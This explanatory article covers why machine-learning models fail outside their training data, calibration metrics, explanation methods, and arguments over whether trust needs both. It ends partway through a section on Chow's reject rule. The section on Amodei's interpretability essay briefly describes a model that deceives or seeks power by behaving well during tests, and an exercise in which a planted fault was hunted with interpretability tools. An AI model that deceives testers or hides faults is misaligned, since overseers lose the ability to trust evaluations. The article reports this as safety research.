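# AI systems outside their training data: why they fail, and whether trust requires confidence estimates and explanations

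## What it means for a model to be outside its training data, to be calibrated and to be explained

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted until the outputs match a collection of examples. Most AI systems now in use contain at least one, such as a classifier that reads retina scans, the perception software in a self-driving car or the large language model behind a chatbot. Because a model's behaviour comes from examples and not from rules written by an engineer, its makers cannot be sure what it will do with an input unlike those examples. Researchers and lawmakers have mostly proposed two safeguards: having the system report how likely its answer is to be right, and making it possible to obtain an explanation of how the answer was produced.

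### Fitting a model and testing it

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard setting, supervised learning. The learning algorithm receives pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as a retina scan and y is the right answer, such as "diseased". The theory assumes that all the pairs come independently from one probability distribution over inputs and answers, called the training distribution. Nobody knows this distribution, only the sample of examples from it. A loss function puts a number on each error, and training searches a family of candidate functions for one with a low average loss on the sample. The builders want a low expected loss over the whole distribution, but the average loss on the sample is an unreliable guide to that, because a flexible model can memorise the training examples.

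Engineers therefore hold some examples back and measure the model's errors on them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together make the test score informative. The test examples must be independent of the model (not used to train it), they must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. By the law of large numbers, the measured error is then a good estimate of the expected error on new cases from that distribution, but it does not estimate the error at a different hospital or in a different decade.

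The usual way to make a test set, splitting one dataset at random, hides this limit. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that such a split can leave the same artefact in both halves. Suppose a clinic photographed most of its diseased patients with one camera and most of its healthy patients with another. A model that learned to tell the cameras apart would do well in training and equally well on the held-out half, but fail at a clinic with only one camera. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report says that AI evaluations in general often fail to predict real-world performance.

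### How conditions can change

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution produces rarely or never, so whether an input qualifies depends on the training set. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. A fox is out of distribution for this classifier, but so is a dog of a breed missing from the photographs. The dog is much harder to flag because it closely resembles the dogs in the training set.

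Distribution shift is the broader term for a difference between the conditions of training and use. The joint distribution of inputs x and answers y is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is how probable each answer is given that input. Either factor can change between training and use.

Researchers use the term covariate shift when only p(x) changes, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) describes a hypothetical self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco that encounters snow in Boston. A pedestrian in the snow is still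 a pedestrian, but the model may fail to recognize one because it has seen few or no such images.

A change in p(y | x) is a change in the link between input and answer. In an example adapted from Valdenegro-Toro, a cough that suggested a cold in 2019 suggested a possible coronavirus infection a year later. The terminology is unsettled. Hodge and colleagues use "concept shift" for a change in the labelling of the same inputs and "label shift" for a change in the mix of answers. By Bayes' rule, though, a change in how common a disease is also changes what a given symptom implies. Pure concept shift is awkward for safety because the inputs look exactly as they did before, so no check on the inputs alone can detect it.

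An input can also be of a wholly new kind, such as a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the term semantic shift for the appearance of classes that were not in the training data. Most classifiers rely on what Valdenegro-Toro calls the closed-set assumption, that the training data includes every class there is. Such a classifier has no correct label for the new sign.

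### From raw scores to "confidence"

The reason lies in the last step of the calculation. A neural network that sorts inputs into K classes first produces K raw scores, z₁ to z_K, which can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. For raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for "cat", "dog" and "rabbit", the softmax gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. The network's answer is therefore "cat". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls the 84% the network's confidence, meaning the probability that the answer is correct.

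That name describes what users would like the number to be, but the formula does not make it so. The formula uses only the differences between the raw scores, so lowering each score by ten points, to −6, −8 and −9, still yields 84% for "cat". The probabilities must also sum to one over the available classes. As Rudner and Toner observe, a system that reads handwritten zip codes must therefore distribute 100% over the ten digits even when the image shows a squashed bug. Adding an eleventh option for "none of the above" would require examples of everything that is not a digit, which nobody can collect. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the failure with an image classifier that put 83% on "typewriter keyboard" for one picture and 88% on "stone wall" for another, and was wrong about both.

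Language models can also write a confidence, such as "I am about 80% sure", as part of an answer. This figure may not match any probability inside the network, but one can check either number against how often the model's answers are correct.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other confidence level. Guo and colleagues express this as P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p for all p between 0 and 1.

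To measure the departure from this ideal, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so it needs no bins. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting language models' successes, uses this form. Lower is better on both measures.

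For example, a model that gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and gets 72 right is overconfident. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.72 − 0.90| = 0.18. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the score is (72 × 0.01 + 28 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.234.

*Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) gives a formula that splits this score into two parts. The calibration part is the squared gap, (0.90 − 0.72)² = 0.0324. The remainder, which the paper calls refinement, is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, and the two add up to 0.234 again. Changing the stated 90% to 72% would remove the calibration part but not change the refinement part, because refinement depends on whether the confidences separate the answers into mostly right and mostly wrong groups.

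The AUROC measures this ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. The table compares four invented models, each with 72 right answers out of 100.

| Confidence assigned | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
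|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to every answer | 0.18 | 0.234 | 0.50 |
| 72% to every answer | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 90% to 60 answers (54 right), 45% to 40 answers (18 right) | 0 | 0.153 | 0.77 |
| 99% to the same 60 answers, 80% to the same 40 | 0.19 | 0.207 | 0.77 |

Accuracy is the same in every row, but the models differ greatly in how useful they would be. The model that assigns 72% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. A clinic could practise abstention with the model in the third row, passing the 40 doubtful cases to a doctor and keeping the other 60 answers, 90% of which are right. The model in the last row allows the same sorting, but anyone who took its confidence at face value would be badly misled, because fewer than half of the answers it gives 80% confidence are correct.

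A low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence of quality. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) notes that random guessing gets an ECE of about zero on a test set with equal numbers of each class, because with ten classes, a guess at 10% confidence is right 10% of the time. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) found a similar problem with a published method that replaces each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin. Applied to the outputs of seven image classifiers, the method cut the calibration part of the Brier score by more than four fifths. But average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 89.0% on a ten-class collection of images and from 77.5% to 48.3% on a hundred-class one, and the overall Brier score more than doubled. A smoother correction improved calibration by less but kept accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of its original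 level.

Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were markedly overconfident, whereas *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Calibration, like test accuracy, is an average over a distribution, so each finding holds for the data the researchers used. Rudner and Toner stress that nothing guarantees a model will stay calibrated on inputs that differ meaningfully from its training data. Calibration also doesn't establish how reliable a prediction is for a particular person. A patient wants to know how reliable the test is for her, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman remark, but a model can be calibrated overall while it is overconfident about one group of patients and underconfident about another.

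### Two reasons for being unsure

A confidence of 50% can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing predicted. For example, nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, however many earlier tosses they have studied. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more information reduces it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast the coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who has never studied Swahili might also say fifty-fifty, but a dictionary would settle the question.

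A single probability does not show which of the two kinds of uncertainty it reflects, and the right next step depends on which it is. More training examples can reduce uncertainty about the Swahili word but not about the coin. Uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs is of the same kind as uncertainty about the Swahili word, so a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should rise on them. Many methods of out-of-distribution detection (flagging unusual inputs before anyone uses the answer) depend on this rise.

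The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clear than the examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap heavily on one measured feature may separate cleanly once a second feature is added, which reduces uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) observes that physicists and machine-learning researchers also mean different things by "model" when they discuss what is uncertain. Here, aleatoric uncertainty means uncertainty that more data of the same kind would not remove.

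### Four things people call an explanation

Even a perfectly calibrated 90% comes without grounds. People who ask for the grounds may have any of four things in mind.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, so the calculation itself serves as the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents one that predicts whether a person released from jail will be arrested again. It consists of three if-then rules about age and the number of past crimes, which an algorithm found in data. Rudin reports that the rules are as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that is widely used in the US justice system and needs more than 130 factors.

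Large neural networks do not allow that, so engineers often apply a separate method after the fact. Such a post hoc explanation might be a second, simpler model that imitates the first, or a map of the image regions that most affected the output. An explanation is faithful only if it matches what the model computed, and a plausible one may not. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation that used race instead could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would explain them by a factor the original did not use.

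A user can ask a language model to explain its decision. The reasons it gives are also generated text, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that they are often plausible but may bear no relationship to the computation that produced the decision.

The most ambitious kind of explanation is an account of the model's internal workings, the goal of a field called mechanistic interpretability. According to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), researchers in this field trace causal pathways through a network to identify what particular neurons or layers contribute to a prediction. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this aim of understanding the whole model with the easier one of justifying a single output. Examining a model's internals does not guarantee a faithful explanation either. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language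 Models* (2026) classes these techniques as post hoc too, because some of the main tools only approximate the network's activity. Experiments that alter a component and observe how the output changes provide stronger evidence, but their many small findings are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

All four concern how a model reaches its output, not whether the output is true. Mukundan and colleagues note that a hiring model may show which features lowered an applicant's score even when there is no evidence that those features indicate a lack of integrity.

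Confidence estimates and explanations thus provide different information, and a system can offer either without the other. Valdenegro-Toro sees some agreement that people need both before they can trust a model. Others would judge a system by its results, and Mukundan and colleagues accept that a randomised trial can show that a system improves an outcome without a complete explanation of its internals. They disagree about the deployment requirement, that is, whether a system must offer confidence estimates, explanations, both or neither before anyone may use it.

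## The case for requiring both confidence and explanation

The argument for requiring both starts from the limits of testing. Engineers can test a system only in conditions that somebody thought of, and Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observe in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that for complex tasks nobody can list every scenario in which the system may fail. When one of the missing scenarios turns up in use, as some will, the test score is of little help to the doctor or judge who must decide whether to act on the output. A signal that the model is unsure would let the user set the output aside, and an explanation would let the user check the reasons for it against knowledge that the training data did not contain. Proponents want both because a model can be confident and wrong, and a sensible-sounding reason doesn't show how reliable it is.

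Requiring confidence estimates has a precedent in safety engineering. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) define safety in terms of risk, epistemic uncertainty and the harm from unwanted outcomes, and find that a low average loss is not always a sufficient goal. They apply engineering safety strategies to machine learning, and one of the strategies is "safe fail", which means designing a machine to do no harm when it breaks down. A model can fail safely by abstaining when its confidence is low, provided that its confidence is reliably low when it is wrong.

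Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations as well as confidence estimates because some kinds of ignorance cannot be expressed as a probability. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and calculate with it. They cannot do this when their statement of the problem leaves something out, such as a standard of fairness too abstract to write into a loss function. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this incompleteness, and they see explanations as one way to make its effects visible.

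### Errors that come with high confidence

In *Explainable AI*, Davey (2017) interviews Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who has studied cases in which confidence gives no warning. In one example from the interview, a classifier has learned to recognise dogs from photographs of brown and black dogs only. Given a picture of a white dog, it may put a very high probability on "not a dog". Engineers can program a system to request help with "known unknowns", the inputs on which its confidence is low. The system will not request help with the white dog, which is an "unknown unknown", because its confidence is high.

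Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, define an unknown unknown as an input x for which the model's answer M(x) is wrong and its confidence in that answer is above a chosen threshold τ. A rule that refers cases to a person only when confidence is below τ will therefore never refer an unknown unknown. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, trace such errors mainly to mismatches between the training data and the cases the model is later used on.

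The errors tend to cluster in what Bansal and Weld call blind spots. In one image-classification task, most of the first confident errors a search found were pictures of striped tabby cats near a cage. Finding a blind spot takes human work, because confidence scores typically don't show where the errors are. Lakkaraju and colleagues group inputs with similar features and confidence, ask a person for the right answers to a few, and use those answers to decide which groups to examine further. Bansal and Weld objected that this kind of search keeps returning near-duplicates, such as the tabbies, and designed one that favours errors unlike those already found. Either search can show a hospital where its model fails but not the cause. Weld told Davey that people will then want to know why the model made those mistakes and why it was so confident.

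### The pneumonia model

An explanation can expose a mistake that neither test scores nor confidence would reveal, as a medical example shows. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. They reached an AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks the patients who died above those who survived, of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted features.

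A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules from the same kind of data, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they thought the rule was probably a true pattern in the data. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek care early, and hospitals usually sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

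Tests on held-out patients could not have revealed the problem, because those patients had received the same intensive care and the low predicted risks were right for them. Confidence estimates would not have revealed it either, since the model could have been perfectly calibrated and patients with asthma were not unusual inputs. The link between asthma and survival would have changed only when the hospital began to act on the predictions, so using the model would itself have caused the concept shift.

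The team rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. That model had learned the same pattern, but a person could correct it by changing one weight. The researchers also knew ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but rejected them because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have classified them as safe to send home.

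Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up one curve for each feature and ten further terms for pairs of features:

risk score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

probability of death = 1 / (1 + exp(−risk score))

Doctors can plot every term and see what it contributes. A fever above 41.5°C, for example, adds at least one point, which would raise a patient's risk from 10% to at least about 23%. The asthma term again lowered the score, and the researchers could set it to zero or redraw it. The plots also showed lower predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. The model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried, with an AUROC of 0.857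 against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a popular method whose models are hard to read.

The asthma case has some gaps as evidence. No hospital used the neural networks, and the researchers inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern because it appeared in the readable rules of a different model. Doctors were needed to recognize the problem in those rules. Caruana adds that the pattern is a mistake only for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths should use it, because patients with asthma will presumably keep receiving good care. Whether the model is fit for use therefore depends on how its output will be used, which a probability of death does not indicate.

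### Why an explanation needs a measure of doubt

The same pneumonia model also shows the danger of an explanation without a confidence estimate. Its curve for age shows risk dropping for patients over 100. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) suggests that people who reach that age may get more aggressive care. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the drop isn't real. They fitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, and above the age of 90 the results varied so much that they were consistent with a constant risk. Anyone who saw the curve without its error bars could easily have believed that more aggressive care explained the drop. Weld and Bansal also cite a psychological finding that people think a claim is more likely to be true simply because they have seen an explanation for it.

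In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) explicitly call for both explanations and uncertainty estimates. They consider a military coalition whose analysts must use one another's AI systems at short notice, on data unlike the training data. The analysts have no time to learn from experience when to believe an unfamiliar system, so they must decide how far to trust each output individually. Explanations would show them what the system has learned, and uncertainty estimates would show where that learning has gaps.

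In the paper's example, an analyst uses a neural network that identifies enemy vehicles in camera images. For one vehicle, the explanation shows that the network relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different kinds of vehicle, so the answer may be wrong. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty might not have risen, because nothing in the image is new. A second vehicle has a camouflage pattern that the enemy has only just introduced. The network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is high, so the analyst knows not to rely on the classification. An explanation alone could have misled the analyst, because the network's internal representation of such an unfamiliar image may be meaningless, and any explanation based on it may be too.

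Tomsett and colleagues concede that their example is "somewhat contrived", and they did not test it on analysts. It also assumes that the vehicle classifier will have low confidence when a vehicle's colouring was missing from the training data. Weld's white dog casts doubt on this, because its colouring was also missing and the dog classifier is still confident. The cases differ because Weld has ordinary confidence scores in mind, whereas Tomsett and colleagues want a separate estimate of how far an input lies from the training data. They list several methods for producing this estimate and say that all of them have unsolved problems. Requiring both confidence and explanation therefore demands more than displaying the softmax probability next to the answer.

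The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a similar combination in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). Under three of the principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs, its intended users should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only in the conditions its designers intended and only when it has sufficient confidence. For example, if a user gives a bird classifier a picture of an apple, it should decline to name a species and explain that it found no bird. If the picture shows a blurred bird, it should again decline, and explain that there is a bird but the image is too poor to identify the species.

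According to Phillips and colleagues, the principles get their strength from being followed together. But they accept that some AI systems may need no explanations, and they apply the principles only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise see no need for explanation where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where study and real use have validated a system well enough. Phillips and colleagues also point out that people meet the same standards poorly. In experiments, people have given reasons for choices they never made, although they can judge better than chance whether one of their decisions was right.

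### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that developers should build models people can read for high-stakes decisions, rather than add explanations to opaque ones. She argues that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which. Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Experiments are needed to determine how often such explanations are faithful.

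Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and past offences. In her experience, simple and complex methods perform about equally well on such data once analysts have prepared it properly. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it arose. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

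The pneumonia results partly bear her out. The readable model of 2015 beat random forests, but in the 1990s logistic regression had trailed the neural networks by a wide margin on one dataset. A simple model can lose accuracy, then, and recovering it may take a better kind of readable model. Rudin admits that building one can be hard work. The algorithm that found her three-rule alternative to COMPAS, the proprietary tool for predicting arrests, searches for the list of rules f that minimises

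share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules in f

With λ = 0.01, another rule is justified only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. Problems of this type are computationally hard in general, although the algorithm solved this one in under a minute. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile because complexity causes its own errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries on a form with 130 items, and the errors are independent, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

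Some readable models also state a probability. Another system that Rudin describes adds or subtracts a point for each of five facts about a released prisoner's age and earlier arrests, and a total of 2 means a 73.1% risk of arrest within three years. A judge sees both the risk and the reasons for it. But the system would give the same 73.1% in a city with a very different pattern of arrests, so it gives no warning when it is used outside its training data.

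Rudin's argument is weakest for images, sound and language. Tomsett and colleagues note that neural networks do well on these because people find it hard to specify useful features by hand, and that a strict rule in favour of interpretable models would exclude them from high-stakes work. Rudin replies that developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. The law she proposes is also narrower than her paper's title suggests. For certain high-stakes decisions, it would ban a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

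### Amodei's case for looking inside powerful models

Nobody has an interpretable model that can replace a large language model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei argues that developers must therefore learn to understand the models they have. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds such models and hopes to profit from interpretability. He says that training produces mechanisms inside a language model that nobody designed, and that developers who do not understand these mechanisms cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.

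Amodei's main worry is that a model might deceive people or seek power. Tests of outward behaviour are unreliable because a deceptive model might behave well during the test. He compares them to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. A confidence score would not help either, because the danger is harmful actions rather than mistaken answers. He wants something like a medical scan that would check the whole model for a wide range of faults before release. Because he expected future systems to have a great deal of autonomy, he called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

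Anthropic's researchers had by then identified more than 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. In one experiment, a team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. This falls well short of a scan that finds faults nobody planted. Amodei expected a dependable scan to take five to ten years to develop, although Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

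He did not ask governments to require such scans before deployment. He wrote that the methods were so immature that it was unclear what a law should require of companies. He proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

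## The case for trusting a system without explanations

Rudin and Amodei both treat ignorance of how a system works as a reason not to rely on it. Doctors, however, have often relied on treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it is still uncertain why it works. One view is that AI systems should be judged the same way, so good results in proper tests are enough to justify trusting them. A second view is that a system must also recognise the cases it cannot handle, but need not give reasons for its answers.

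### The analogy with drug trials

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the comparison with medicine in 2019. He begins by asking why people expect experts to explain themselves. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the relevant causes well enough to calculate the loads in advance. Medicine's knowledge of causes is much patchier, so London thinks a trial result is often more reliable than the theory offered to explain it. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there.

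Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another case, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

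London adds that doctors are often opaque themselves. When a patient differs from the people in a trial, doctors adjust the treatment using associations they may be unable to explain. If an opaque model makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives, rejecting it means more missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

London also argues that a hospital could have used the pneumonia model's predictions to find groups who needed more than the usual care. It would have been a mistake to use them to decide whom to send home, because the data did not record what treatment each patient had received. He would prevent this mistake by restricting use. He wants an AI system's approval to list the decisions it has been validated for, as a drug's label lists the conditions it is approved to treat. Developers would first test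 the system on several datasets to find where its accuracy drops. They would then compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows new patients instead of reusing old records. Audits would continue after approval.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by considering what an explanation can do for a single patient. They argued, according to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but that a doctor usually can't tell whether the explanation of one output makes sense and falls back on intuition. If a method highlights the part of a scan that contains a kidney, the doctor will assume that the network recognised the kidney, although it may have responded to something else in the same area. Ghassemi and her colleagues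 prefer rigorous validation. Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem mostly affects images, because an entry in a medical record, such as a glucose level, has a clear meaning and a doctor can judge whether it ought to matter.

A system can give bad advice along with a reason that everyone understands. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a failure of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. The system recommended a drug to a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, although the drug is used only when the cancer has spread there. It cited a study in which the drug had worked. This mistake was obvious, but the citation could have made a less obvious one more credible.

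### Behavior certificates

A more general argument comes from Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, who claims that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. Shen regards a model as a tool and asks what exactly someone is trusting it to do. The answer takes the form of a "trust contract", which specifies a distribution of inputs, one or more tasks and a criterion of success. The model's trustworthiness is then a probability:

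P(model succeeds on the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Shen calls the pieces of evidence "behavior certificates". Each one pairs an observation with a conclusion about what the model will do, as in these examples:

- Engineers measure an average loss of 1.2 on held-out examples. They conclude that the expected loss on the training distribution is 1.2.
- A tester finds a photograph that the model classifies correctly when upright and wrongly when rotated. The tester concludes that it will probably get other rotated images wrong.
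- An analysis of a model shows that it uses spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. The analyst concludes that it will probably miss chocolate sauce when there is no spoon in the picture.

The third certificate comes from an interpretability method, but it matters to trust only because it predicts behaviour. Shen suggests grading certificates from 1 to 5 on correctness (how well the conclusion follows), relevance to the contract and ease of understanding. A mathematical proof might get a 5 for correctness but only a 1 or 2 for relevance. Early medical models often came with certificates that were relevant but incorrect, because developers tested a model on data from hospital A and concluded that it would work at hospital B.

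The claim that black-box access is sufficient for trust follows almost directly from the definitions. If trust is a judgement about behaviour, anyone who can run the model on any input can collect the evidence without looking inside it. The claim that interpretability is insufficient rests on experience. Programmers test complicated software even after reading the code, and a theory of how a drug works does not replace a trial. On this second claim, Shen is more modest than the paper's subtitle, accepting that inspection alone can be enough for a simple model with a simple task and saying only that running the model is necessary "on many real problems".

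Being able to run a model on any input doesn't help much if you don't know which inputs to try. Anyone with access to the pneumonia networks could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and compared the predicted risks. But this test would not have revealed patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Shen grants that interpretability has an advantage here, because a person who understands how a model reaches its answers can predict some of its failures without collecting data, and can notice that something is unfair before working out which definition of fairness it violates.

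### Conditions that no trial included

The main objection to relying on tested performance is that a trial covers only the conditions tried. Cinà and colleagues point out that clinical trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and quickly go out of date. They agree that every medical AI system needs thorough evaluation, but see no reason for this to exclude explanations. They also question the analogy with drugs. Hospitals allow only specialists to operate radiography machines, because operators need some knowledge of how a complex device works to control the ways it can fail.

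Cinà and colleagues add that explanations can eliminate implausible models before a trial begins. The pneumonia case supports them, because the readable rules exposed the danger to people with asthma without putting anyone at risk. A trial of the decision to send patients home might well have exposed it too, but only by sending some people with asthma home.

London can reply that his proposal never allowed use outside the tested conditions. The approval would cover only named decisions, and the audits would catch changes. Shen similarly answers that good results at hospital A support a conclusion only about hospital A. These replies are sound, but they require somebody to notice when conditions have changed, and the model may give no sign of the change between audits.

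They also assume that the trials take place. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, a 2026 review of AI in fertility treatment, found that most published studies used past records from a single centre. According to the review, prospective evaluation and validation at several centres are still uncommon. Several of the studies attached explanations to their models, but these do not make up for the missing trials.

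### Chow's rule

The second view makes the system itself responsible for recognising cases it should not decide. Its mathematical basis is a rule named after C. K. Chow, who set it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and sending the case to a person costs c. This last cost covers the person's time and any mistakes the person makes. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is

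p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Sending the case to a person costs c whatever the right answer is. Giving the answer is therefore cheaper when 1 − p < c, which is the same as

p > 1 − c

In a clinic where an error costs 1 and a doctor's review costs c = 0.2, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. Suppose it is 95% confident about 60 of 100 patients, 70% confident about 30 and 60% confident about 10. If these figures are correct, answering every case produces 3 + 9 + 4 = 16 errors on average, at a cost of 16. Sending every case to the doctor costs 100 × 0.2 = 20. Under Chow's rule, the model answers the first 60 cases and the doctor takes the other 40, at an average cost of 3 + 40 × 0.2 = 11.

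The right threshold depends on how bad a review is compared with an error. If a review were 0.35 times as bad, the threshold would drop to 65%, and only the last 10 patients would go to the doctor. With two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 50%, so a system should never refer cases for review if a review is at least half as bad as an error.

The derivation does not require an explanation. If p is correct, an explanation can improve the decision only by giving the user grounds to revise p. It can do so when the user has information the model lacks, as the analyst did in Tomsett and colleagues' camouflage example. If nobody with such information will see the output, following the rule is already the best use of the information available.

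### When the confidence is wrong

The rule requires the correct value of p, but a real model only estimates it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. In the clinic example, suppose a new camera makes the model wrong on 30% of the 60 patients for whom it reports 95% confidence. It now makes 18 errors on them instead of 3, and the total cost rises from 11 to 26. Sending everyone to the doctor would have cost 20.

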